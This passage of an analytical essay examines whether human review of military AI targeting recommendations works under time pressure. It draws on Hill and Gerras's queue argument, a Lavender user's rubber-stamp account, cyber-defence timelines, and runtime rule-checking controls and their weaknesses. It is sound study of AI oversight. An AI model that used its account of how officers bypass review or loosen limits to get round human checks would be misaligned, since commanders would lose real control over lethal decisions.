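These checks assume that a person improves the system, or would if they paid attention. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, professors at the Army War College, dispute this assumption for high-intensity war. The title refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on an accelerating conveyor belt. When they fall behind, they eat the chocolates or hide them in their clothes. Their supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates, so she has the belt sped up.

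Hill and Gerras accept for the sake of argument that people and machines each have abilities the other lacks. They argue that the two won't necessarily do better together, because the person has to work at the machine's pace. Suppose agents send an officer 60 recommendations an hour and the officer can check 40. After six hours, 120 are waiting, and a new one arriving then will wait three hours, by which time it may be useless.

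Officers faced with a queue of AI recommendations will probably improvise to clear it. They may approve recommendations in batches without knowing what each batch contains, accept whatever the AI recommends, or change its settings without permission so that it shows them less or handles more decisions itself. The commander would still believe that people were in control. Because the parts of such a system depend closely on one another, a small change to one officer's settings could also cause failures elsewhere.

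The closest evidence Hill and Gerras offer is an account by a user of Lavender, an AI system that Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. The user described spending 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval". This supports their prediction about how people behave under pressure. It does not show that the strikes would have been better without human review, and Hill and Gerras cite no experiment that compares reviewed and unreviewed strikes.

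An article in The Cipher Brief makes a narrower case, starting with cyber defence. According to one industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack using it fell from about a year in 2021 to under a day in 2026. A defender who waits for a person to approve each repair may be too late, and if that person approves repairs without checking them, the delay adds no safety. The article recommends either slowing or narrowing the task until people can properly review the work, or admitting that the system is autonomous and designing its controls accordingly.

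People can control a fast system by setting limits beforehand and reviewing what happened afterwards, without approving each action. Richard and colleagues describe software that checks each action against written rules when the agent attempts it, and blocks any action that breaks them. Testers can later replay the run at any speed. Richard and colleagues also want test results to have expiry conditions and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. Someone would then have to keep deciding whether the agents were still fit for use.

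This answers much of Hill and Gerras's objection, but limits also have weaknesses. A rule against striking near schools would not have saved the school in Minab, because the targeting database listed the site as military. Officers might also loosen the limits to clear a growing queue, so changing them should require permission from someone who is not trying to clear the queue. A review cannot undo a strike, so this approach is safer for actions that people can reverse, such as sending a drone to look at something.

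Hill and Gerras also assume that nobody can slow the rate at which recommendations arrive. This is true of a missile attack, but less so of a planned campaign against fixed buildings, where the commander chooses how many targets to strike each day. If officers can properly check 40 recommendations an hour, the commander could limit the agents to 40. The force would miss some opportunities, and an enemy without such a limit might move faster. The commander would have to weigh these disadvantages against the mistakes the officers would catch.
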